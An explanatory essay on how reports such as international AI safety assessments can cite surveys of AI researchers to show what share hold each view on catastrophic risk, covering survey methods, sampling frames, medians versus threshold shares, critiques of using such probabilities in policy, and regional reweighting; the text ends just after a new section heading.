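# Citing Surveys of AI Researchers to Show How Many Hold Each View on Catastrophic Risk

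## Why a report would count experts, and which surveys exist

Surveys of AI researchers ask people who work on artificial intelligence where the technology is heading and what harm it could do. Several ask about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity or does something about as bad. The answers are particularly useful for consensus assessments, which are reports in which a panel of experts sums up the state of knowledge for governments. The main one in this field is the International AI Safety Report, whose panel is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI researchers disagree widely on how likely a catastrophe is, so such a report needs a way to describe how opinion splits.

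Writers usually say that "some experts think AI could cause a catastrophe, while others disagree". That is true whether experts split 50 to 50 or 95 to 5, but many readers will probably picture something near an even split, because the sentence gives both views about the same weight. If the real split is 95 to 5, the writer has created false balance, which means presenting two views as if they had equal support when they do not. This error can favour either side, depending on whether the minority takes the risk seriously or dismisses it.

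Readers also interpret the word "some" according to what they already believe. Katja Grace leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she writes that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she counts correcting that assumption among the main reasons to ask. Someone who assumes this will read "some experts" as a handful of eccentrics. Whatever they believe, readers who see only "some experts" don't learn the size of each camp. A camp is a group of experts who share a position on AI risk, and its size is its share of a defined population, such as everyone who published at a given set of conferences.

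Quoting eminent people or citing open letters can also convey a division of opinion, but neither shows how many researchers hold each view. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of danger to civilisation while prominent colleagues hold dramatically different views ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe). A report that quotes one laureate from each side has the same problem as the sentence "some think, others disagree". Two open letters drew many signatures in 2023, but nobody knows how many researchers read them and declined to sign, so the signatures don't show what share of researchers agreed. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and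 wanted to know whether AI researchers at large agreed with those voices.

### How the counting began

In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, described a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite it as a forerunner of their own survey of 2012 and 2013. They ran theirs because some people were worried about superintelligent AI while others treated it as science fiction, and nobody knew how many held each view. They approached 549 people, drawn from two sets of conference participants, the members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, and 170 answered. AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the first ESPAI in 2016 and have repeated it three times.

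### The terms, with ten invented answers

Suppose an official wants to know what the 1,000 AI researchers at her country's universities think about catastrophic risk. Those 1,000 people are her population, the people the survey is meant to describe. She has a directory that names only 800 of them. That directory is her sampling frame, the list from which she invites people. The 200 researchers missing from it have no chance of taking part.

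Suppose someone surveying AI researchers picks 50 names at random and emails them. Ten of the emails bounce, and ten of the 40 people she reaches answer. Her response rate, the share of people successfully contacted who answered, is 25%. Dividing by all 50 would give 20%, so it's worth checking which denominator a survey team used. AI Impacts leaves out bounced emails, and on that basis reports 15% for ESPAI 2023. The 30 people who didn't answer may think differently from the ten who did. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, her results will overstate how worried researchers are. This error is called non-response bias, and it depends on both how many people didn't answer and how much their views differ from those of the people who did.

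The official asks, "What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad?", and each person answers with a number from 0 to 100%, called an elicited probability. She can't tell from the number whether the respondent has had a considered estimate for years or made one up on the spot. The ten answers she receives, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 50%.

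The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten answers it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, which here is 100 divided by 10, or 10%. One person's answer of 50% makes up half of that sum. If that person had said 90%, the mean would have risen to 14% and the median would have stayed at 5%. The same thing happened when Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which human-level AI would arrive. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean about four decades past the median. Neither statistic is always the right one. The median better describes the person in the middle, while the mean gives weight to people with extreme views, whom a report's readers may or may not want to know about.

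To measure the size of a camp, the official needs the threshold share, which is the share of respondents who gave a probability at or above a chosen level. Four of her ten people gave 10% or more, so the threshold share at 10% is 40%. At 5% it is 60%, and at 20% it is 10%. One writer could call the worried camp "a majority" and another "a small minority" based on the same ten answers, so a threshold share means little unless the writer states the threshold.

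The official could also have avoided numbers and asked, "How concerned are you about an AI catastrophe?", with the choices "not at all", "a little", "substantially" and "extremely". This is an agreement-scale question, which survey researchers often call a Likert scale. People choose from a fixed set of answers to show how far they agree with a statement or how concerned they are. It is easier to answer, but the answers can't be reliably converted into probabilities. Of the two people who said 5%, one might tick "substantially" because they find a one-in-twenty chance of extinction dreadful, while the other might tick "a little" because the odds are 19 to 1 against.

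Phrasing can affect the answers even to a probability question. The official could ask about the same event in two ways, requesting a percentage from half her sample and "one chance in how many" from the other half. If the two halves give very different answers, she has found a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its subject.

### What the best-known number means

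The most quoted figure from these surveys is 5%, from ESPAI 2023. In that survey, "high-level machine intelligence" means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Müller and Bostrom had used the same phrase for a lower bar, machines that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person.) Respondents were asked to assume that such machines will exist at some point, and to give a probability for each of five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

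So at least half of the 2,704 people who answered gave that outcome a probability of 5% or more. The 5% median is a probability, not the share of researchers who expect extinction or hold any other view. To state how many researchers see a serious risk, a writer has to choose a threshold and count the individual answers that meet it.

### The surveys a report could cite

Besides the ESPAI series and the work of Field and of O'Donovan's team at University College London, several surveys have asked AI experts for their views. Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI carried out an AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed AI experts in the United States. The Association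 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled its members for a report on the future of AI research. The most recent is a survey of AI researchers that Sandle (2026) covered for the news site Digital Journal in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

| Survey | Who ran it | When | Who was invited | How many answered |
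| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators | 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) | 352 |
| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts and collaborators | 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts and collaborators | October 2023 | Authors of 2022 papers at five AI conferences and in one journal | 2,778 |
| ESPAI 2024 | AI Impacts | 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | Results not out |
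| NLP Community Metasurvey | Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Researchers in natural language processing | 480 |
| University College London survey | O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | AI researchers in industry, universities and government | 4,260 |
| AI Risk Global Pulse Check | UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | June 2024 | Experts known to the body and to UN staff | About 350 |
| Survey of US AI experts | Pew Research Center | August to October 2024, published 2025 | Authors and presenters at AI conferences who live in the US | 1,013 |
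| AAAI members' survey | AAAI | Published 2025 | Members of the society | 475 |
| Survey of AI experts | Field | Published February 2025 | AI experts | 111 |
| Survey reported in November 2026 | Original not traced | Reported 7 November 2026 | AI researchers | No count to cite |

The last column gives the number of people who took part in each survey, but the number who answered any single question can be much smaller. The ESPAI team keeps its questionnaire short by showing most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. AI Impacts has repeatedly explained this to critics who thought people had skipped the questions on extinction. Because the selection is random, the smaller group still represents everyone who took the survey, but with more statistical noise. A report that cites an ESPAI result should give the number of people who answered that question, not the 2,778 who took the survey.

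A report can also easily count one survey twice. The ESPAI 2023 results came out as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and later under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, with the authors in a different order. Two papers also seem to report the same answers to the University College London survey. Tech Brew (2025), a technology newsletter, covered a preprint based on 4,260 answers, and the paper of March 2026 describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. A report that cited all four papers as separate evidence would be relying on only two surveys.

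ESPAI 2024 should be the natural update to the 2023 figures, since AI Impacts repeats almost identical questions each time and so can track changes. Its results do not seem to be out as of early December 2026. Grace described them as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the wording was the same in June 2026. An assessment that relies on ESPAI therefore still has to use answers from October 2023.

That is a long time in this field, and every other survey in the table, except the one Sandle covered, dates from early 2025 or before. Tech Brew pointed out in April 2025 that the University College London team had collected its answers before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Field warned that results from only a few years ago may no longer hold.

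The November 2026 survey is the least documented, though it is tempting to cite. A news article is enough to establish that AI researchers were surveyed, but estimating how many hold each view requires the survey team's own account, with the list of people invited, the number who answered and the wording of the questions. Without that account, a report can responsibly mention only that the survey exists.

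## Deciding what the count is evidence for

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of a country's AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. An official could use that count as evidence of researchers' opinions, writing that four in ten see at least a one-in-ten chance. She could also use it as evidence of the risk itself, writing that catastrophe is a serious possibility and giving the survey as her reason.

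The claim about opinion can be true even if every researcher is wrong about the risk. To support it, a survey needs only a representative sample of researchers and a question they understood. The claim about risk also depends on researchers being good at predicting this kind of event. A well-run poll of football fans can establish that 60% of them expect their team to win the league, but that result is not a good reason to bet on the team.

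Grace and colleagues, who conducted the ESPAI survey, warn readers not to treat its predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, though they consider them one useful piece of evidence. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not forecasting, who may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC his own estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

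### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject these numbers as evidence of risk. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, starts from the premise that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. A ban on releasing AI models openly would heavily burden some companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for the reason. Telling them that experts put the risk at 10% answers them only if somebody can explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

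An inductive estimate comes from past events of the same kind, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates how likely a driver is to crash from the records of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difficulty is a matter of degree. Insurers can tolerate estimates that shift by perhaps 20% depending on the data they pick. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

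A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the world works. Asteroid risk can be estimated this way. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of impacts too large for anyone to have seen. Physicists use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress in AI or of how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain. That assumption is shaky, and the estimate doesn't bear on loss of control.

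The ESPAI answers on extinction are subjective estimates, which come from the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates guesses and note how widely they vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, yet the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

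A forecaster who can't explain a number might ask people to trust a good track record instead. The essay answers with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event. G knows it too, but never gives a number below 1%, so G overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On those events, F gains at most about 0.01 points under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts. Averaged over all events, F's lead is under 0.0001 points, while luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3.

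Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring the other, assuming the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts each would be enough, but no human forecaster has a record that long either.

Averaging many people's answers may not make the result reliable, because it can't remove an error that everyone shares. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, some people guess high and others low, so the errors tend to cancel. Grace and colleagues mention this effect as a reason why their aggregate figures might be informative even though individual answers differ so much. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share an error. Many people enter the field because they believe AI can change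 the world, and someone who believes that can rationally worry that the change will be bad.

If AI researchers overrate the power of their own technology, as the essay argues, they will overestimate the danger, and the survey is weaker evidence of risk. It can still be good evidence of opinion, because it set out to count what researchers believe. The essay more or less accepts this, noting that people mostly use these estimates to signal that some group of experts considers the risk significant, and commenting, "If that's all they are, so be it." But it questions whether numbers make a good signal. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%, about a thousand times what the essay would call optimistic. A report can deal with this by printing the spread of answers. In ESPAI 2023, 15% would have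 been well above the median of 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from surveys of researchers. That goes further than their argument supports. They give good reasons to think that the 5% figure doesn't measure the risk, but no reason to doubt that researchers hold the views they reported.

The argument also applies to opinion in one respect, because someone who invents a number on the spot hasn't reported much of an opinion. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. The view may be common throughout the field, or 5% may just be the number people give when they have no settled view.

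Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they repeat that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack any grounding. They add that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus, because the camps differ in worldview and evidence probably won't settle their disagreement. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Most recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described advanced AI as transformative and argued that resilience should be central to managing its risks. If they are right that the camps won't converge, a consensus assessment has more reason to report the size of each camp, since it can't wait for agreement.

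### Grace's reasons for asking anyway

Katja Grace's reply to this kind of criticism, in the AI Impacts FAQ, is partly that the surveys show some people who work in AI are worried. If nobody were, she argues, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. In ESPAI 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. That is more than 1,500 people, so some researchers are worried regardless of how those who didn't reply would have answered. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of a real risk that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Like the open letters of 2023, it shows that some people in the field are worried, but not what share of the field they make up.

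This part of her defence uses the survey only as evidence of opinion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection barely weakens it. The argument also supports a fairly modest conclusion. Someone who learns that a building's engineers disagree about whether the roof is safe has lost a reason to relax and gained a good reason to order an inspection, but still doesn't know how likely the roof is to fall.

The other part of Grace's defence is that policy rests on guesses anyway. A minister who decides whether to rush AI or regulate it is acting on some estimate of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes it down. Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, makes a similar case using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers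 had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

Here Grace does treat the survey as evidence of risk, so the researchers need some skill at forecasting. They need less than Narayanan and Kapoor demand, because their forecasts only have to be better than the alternative. The alternative could be a minister's hunch, which is easy to beat, or the judgment of trained forecasters, who estimated a much lower risk than the AI experts did in the 2022 tournament.

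Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government doesn't have to settle on one estimate of the risk. They say it can choose policies that work across the range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. This seems like a fair question, because a government that rules out every measure that would be wasteful if the risk were negligible is betting that the risk is fairly low.

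The two sides are closer in practice than this exchange suggests. Grace calls the forecasts rough and thinks urgent, dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Neither side wants a government to set a budget by multiplying 5% by the cost of extinction. They disagree about whether policymakers should pay attention to the survey figures at all.

Forecasters might earn some trust by predicting smaller events. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Harford explains that the forecasts range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of 10% of the world's population, and that people can observe the smaller losses. Judging forecasters on smaller losses resembles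 the asteroid method, which works because the same physics governs small and large impacts. An AI system that people can't control may have little in common with one that causes a billion pounds of damage, so skill at forecasting the smaller loss might not carry over.

### The comparison with climate science

Readers may compare surveys of AI researchers with the finding that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Field makes a similar comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, warning that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and likening it to the scepticism about climate science that delayed policy.

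Two well-known studies used different methods and both found 97% agreement that humans are causing climate change. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked earth scientists whether human activity contributes significantly to changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who took part, 82% said yes, as did 75 of the 77 climate specialists who published mostly on climate change. John Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause.

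The climate scientists were judging an established finding. They had temperature records and well-understood physics to go on, and anyone who doubted a climatologist's "yes" could check the evidence. Many people had tested the same claim and could have found it false, so their agreement is some evidence that it is true. ESPAI respondents were guessing about an event that hasn't happened, with no comparable body of measurements to consult. Cook's team could count climate papers because those papers report findings, whereas papers on AI catastrophe mostly make arguments.

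In ESPAI 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave them at least 25%. A report can fairly compare these figures with the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, to show how much more divided AI researchers are. But it shouldn't suggest that the 38% supports a claim about the world in the way that the 97% does.

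### Who counts as an expert

Among earth scientists, agreement rose with specialisation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a similar pattern in AI, where the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Field attributes this to a gap in "safety literacy", meaning that people worry less because they know less. But people may also study safety because they are already worried. Narayanan and Kapoor favour something like this second explanation. They describe the safety community as an echo chamber in which a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment, and say its views deserve no special deference. A survey that asks people about their knowledge and concern only once can't show which came first.

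Other groups can also claim relevant expertise. Researchers who publish on machine learning know how the systems work and how quickly they have improved. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, are practised at estimating how likely events are. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, though they suspect that forecasting also attracts people who worry about AI. Social scientists study how companies and governments behave, which is especially relevant if governance is one of the main unknowns.

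A report on the state of opinion can give a separate, labeled count for each of these groups. Using the answers as evidence of risk requires choosing among the groups, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes that would settle the choice.

The choice of group can matter a lot, and so can the definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's. In late 2025 its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Much of the gap probably comes from the Delphi study's low threshold, which counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion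 as catastrophic. A writer who reports only what "experts think" about the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 could cite either figure.

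## Who was asked: populations, regions and institutions

There is no register of AI researchers like the ones medical councils keep of doctors. Most survey teams in this field, including O'Donovan and colleagues, therefore have to build their own list to sample from, which means they decide whose opinions the survey can include.

An incomplete list can distort the answer if getting onto the list is related to a person's views on risk. Suppose the official's directory is alphabetical by surname, and the 200 researchers are missing because someone lost the last pages. Surnames have nothing to do with worry about AI, so the other 800 will probably give much the same answer as the full thousand would. But if the missing 200 left for jobs at AI companies, the answer may be skewed, because people who take those jobs may think differently about AI.

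### Five ways of making a list

For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Others could rebuild this list, which is a strength, but it leaves out people who build AI systems without publishing and people who publish only at other venues. One co-authored paper was enough to be included, and the median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so it isn't a list of eminent scientists.

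The University College London team surveyed a broader population. It included everyone who wrote any of 43,325 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or language. The team emailed 99,516 of these 165,226 people, chosen at random. They preferred arXiv to a database of journal articles because researchers in companies and government also post there. Their list includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, and about 5% of respondents said AI played little or no part in their job. AI Impacts complained in 2025 that outsiders couldn't inspect how the team had picked its population. The team's 2026 paper gives the categories, dates and counts, which seems to answer most of that complaint.

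AAAI polled its own members, and 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. The respondents had all chosen to join one scientific society, and whether they resemble the rest of the field is unknown.

Pew's experts all live in the United States. That suits a report for Congress, but an international panel that relied on Pew would leave out most of the field, since only a quarter of the University College London respondents worked in the US. Pew also surveyed the American public, which was much easier to sample. In August 2024 it drew 5,961 adults from a standing survey panel and could give a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. The teams that surveyed AI researchers had no such panel.

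The UN advisory body wrote to its own contacts, so it may have reached people in countries whose researchers seldom publish at the big conferences, which would be useful for a global assessment. But outsiders cannot reconstruct the list, and nobody can say what larger group those experts represent.

When a survey samples published researchers, the choice of venues may not matter very much. Grace and colleagues found that ESPAI 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had similar opinions to those from the four venues added that year. That makes sense, because which machine learning conference someone publishes at probably has little to do with their views on extinction risk.

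### Two audiences who chose the topic

Some surveys sample from lists whose membership depends heavily on people's opinions about the risk. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25%. No one gave less than 5%, and the lower quartile was 14%, so at least three-quarters of them put the risk at 10% or more. In ESPAI 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the question.

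An even higher figure comes from a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience before and after a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both polls. Their median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60% band. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers.

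| Who answered | When | What they judged | Answers | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI authors | October 2023 | AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% |
| ESPAI authors | October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 59 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | March 2026 | AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | 40 to 60% band |

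Differences in who was asked don't explain all of this gap. The Summit question wasn't limited to AI, and one respondent said most of their probability came from indirect routes such as nuclear war after a civilisational collapse. The Harvard question told people to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much to stop them, which probably pushed the answers up. It also offered seven answer bands instead of a blank to fill in. Both polls took place more than two years after ESPAI, and AI improved a great deal in that time.

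A cleaner comparison uses a statement whose wording stayed the same. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed with it. Kestin and Soares compare this with a July 2023 poll of American voters, in which 70% agreed with the same sentence, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% did. The two Harvard groups, surveyed about two years apart, differed by more than 50 points. Some of that gap could be a change of mind over time, but much of it is probably due to who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title.

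Audience members' prior familiarity with AI risk didn't predict the estimates they gave before the talk, but they had all chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

Both results are accurate for the people they describe. A report could fairly cite the Summit figure if it says that the figure shows what leaders of the AI safety community think. But a writer misleads readers by shortening "attendees of a summit on existential risk" to "experts" and putting 25% next to ESPAI's 5% as if the second poll had updated the first.

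### Universities, companies and the frontier laboratories

A survey that recruits from an author list can hide divisions within the field. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research and about the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company (the study's definition covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

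Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about how near it was. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. The company researchers said their colleagues discussed these scenarios regularly and their leaders encouraged it. Some academics said that raising the subject at a university could get you laughed at.

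This split could have several explanations, with very different implications for a report. People inside the companies may know more because they have watched the systems improve firsthand. Or people who already believed in rapid progress may have left universities to join the companies, as some interviewees suggested. Others pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. The interviews don't show which explanation matters most.

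The interviews by Field and colleagues can't show how many researchers hold each view. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. The team found ten of the 25 through its own contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Claude, an AI model, sorted the transcripts into the categories used to compare groups. The team didn't ask anyone for a probability of catastrophe. The study is good evidence that a divide exists and of what people on each side say about it, but a report shouldn't present "20 of 25" as "80% of AI researchers".

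The "industry" figure in a large survey may combine researchers at frontier AI companies, who may be more worried about AI's risks, with researchers at other companies, who may be less worried. In ESPAI 2023, respondents in academia and in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. But "industry" there means anyone who works at a company and publishes, and researchers at frontier companies could easily be a small part of that group. In the University College London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

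Author lists also miss frontier researchers who no longer publish. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this to get worse, because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. In their own survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Getting the views of the people who build the most advanced systems would probably require surveying the companies' staff directly, with the companies' help.

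### Which countries the answers come from

A panel that writes for governments worldwide should check whether its figures describe the world's researchers or mainly those in rich countries. The University College London respondents named 92 countries, but 25% of those who gave a country worked in the US, 11% in the UK and 8% in China, and 29% of respondents lived in the European Union. China's share of the world's AI researchers is almost certainly well above 8%. The questionnaire was available only in English, and everyone on the list had published in English.

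The survey reached 714 people in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them were in China or India. That leaves fewer than 300 people for the other 45 countries, an average of about six each. Nearly all of Africa and most of Latin America would fall in that group. These samples are too small to estimate how many researchers in a country such as Nigeria or Peru hold each view.

Grace and colleagues found a larger regional difference in ESPAI. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap in the same direction between Asia and North America, so the difference probably isn't a fluke of one sample.

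The regional results on catastrophe are less consistent. When the question was specifically about extinction or similar disempowerment, people who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. On the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region, while the median for "extremely good" was 15% in the Asian group and 10% in the others. A writer who says that researchers from Asia are more concerned should therefore say which question supports the claim.

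These regional labels are also easy to overinterpret. Someone who took a degree in Beijing and now works in California counts under Asia. China and India share a category, so there is no separate figure for South Asia. The breakdown of long-run effects uses the categories Asia, North America and "other location", so people from Nairobi, São Paulo and Paris share a row.

A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that China's AI companies care mostly about applications and making money. Others with experience of the Chinese research community also reported widespread scepticism. This doesn't necessarily conflict with ESPAI, since a person can expect human-level machines fairly soon and still doubt that they would improve themselves explosively. But a few second-hand remarks can't show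 whether a proper sample from China would raise or lower a global figure. A panel with members from China, Africa, Latin America and South Asia could ask them for surveys in other languages before it treats the English-language ones as all the evidence.

### Adjusting the mix

If a survey has too few people from one group, a statistician can sometimes correct for it by reweighting, which means counting each group in proportion to its real size. The formula is:

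overall share = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × share within the group who hold the view)

For example, the published medians for the ESPAI regions limit what share of each group can hold the view that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment. The median in the Asian group was 10%, so at least half of that group gave 10% or more. The median among the others was 5%, so no more than half of them did. The exact shares below are assumptions that fit those limits, and the weights are also assumptions.

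| Where respondents studied | Gave 10% or more (assumed) | Weight in the sample (assumed) | Weight in the world (assumed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 52% | 30% | 60% |
| Elsewhere | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Overall share giving 10% or more | | 43.6% | 47.2% |

With the sample's weights, the overall share is 0.3 × 52 + 0.7 × 40, or 43.6%, which is within the 41 to 51% that ESPAI found across its three extinction questions. Doubling the Asian group's weight to 0.6 raises the share to 47.2%. The 3.6-point increase is the change in weight (0.3) times the gap between the groups (12 points), so reweighting makes a big difference only if both are large.

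Small changes in the assumptions can still change the wording. If 57% of the Asian group gave 10% or more, instead of 52%, the world figure would be just over 50%, and a writer could say that a majority of researchers gave 10% or more. I wouldn't want a government report to depend on such a small difference.

AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia answered ESPAI at 84% of the average rate, and Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would show AI coming sooner and being riskier. She seems right about the direction, but under the assumptions above, correcting for the lower response rate raises the Asian group's weight only from 30% to about 36%, and the overall share by less than one percentage point. Including researchers who were never on the list could change the overall share far more.

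A small group barely affects the overall result, even if its views are unusual. Suppose researchers at frontier companies make up 3% of the field, and 70% of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, compared with 40% of everyone else. Including them raises the overall share from 40% to 40.9%. Readers would learn almost nothing about those researchers' views from the overall share, so a report should give separate figures for them if any exist.

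Reweighting also requires the real size of each group, which nobody knows without a register. It assumes that the members of a group who replied resemble those who were never invited. English-language authors who studied in Asia may differ a lot from engineers in Shenzhen who publish nothing.

Published subgroup figures need checking before they go into the formula. In one table of the ESPAI preprint, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Another table gives a median of 5% on the same question for those who had thought a lot. Both can't be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. The team has released its anonymised answers, so a writer can try to recalculate the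 shares.

### Signatures and lists of names

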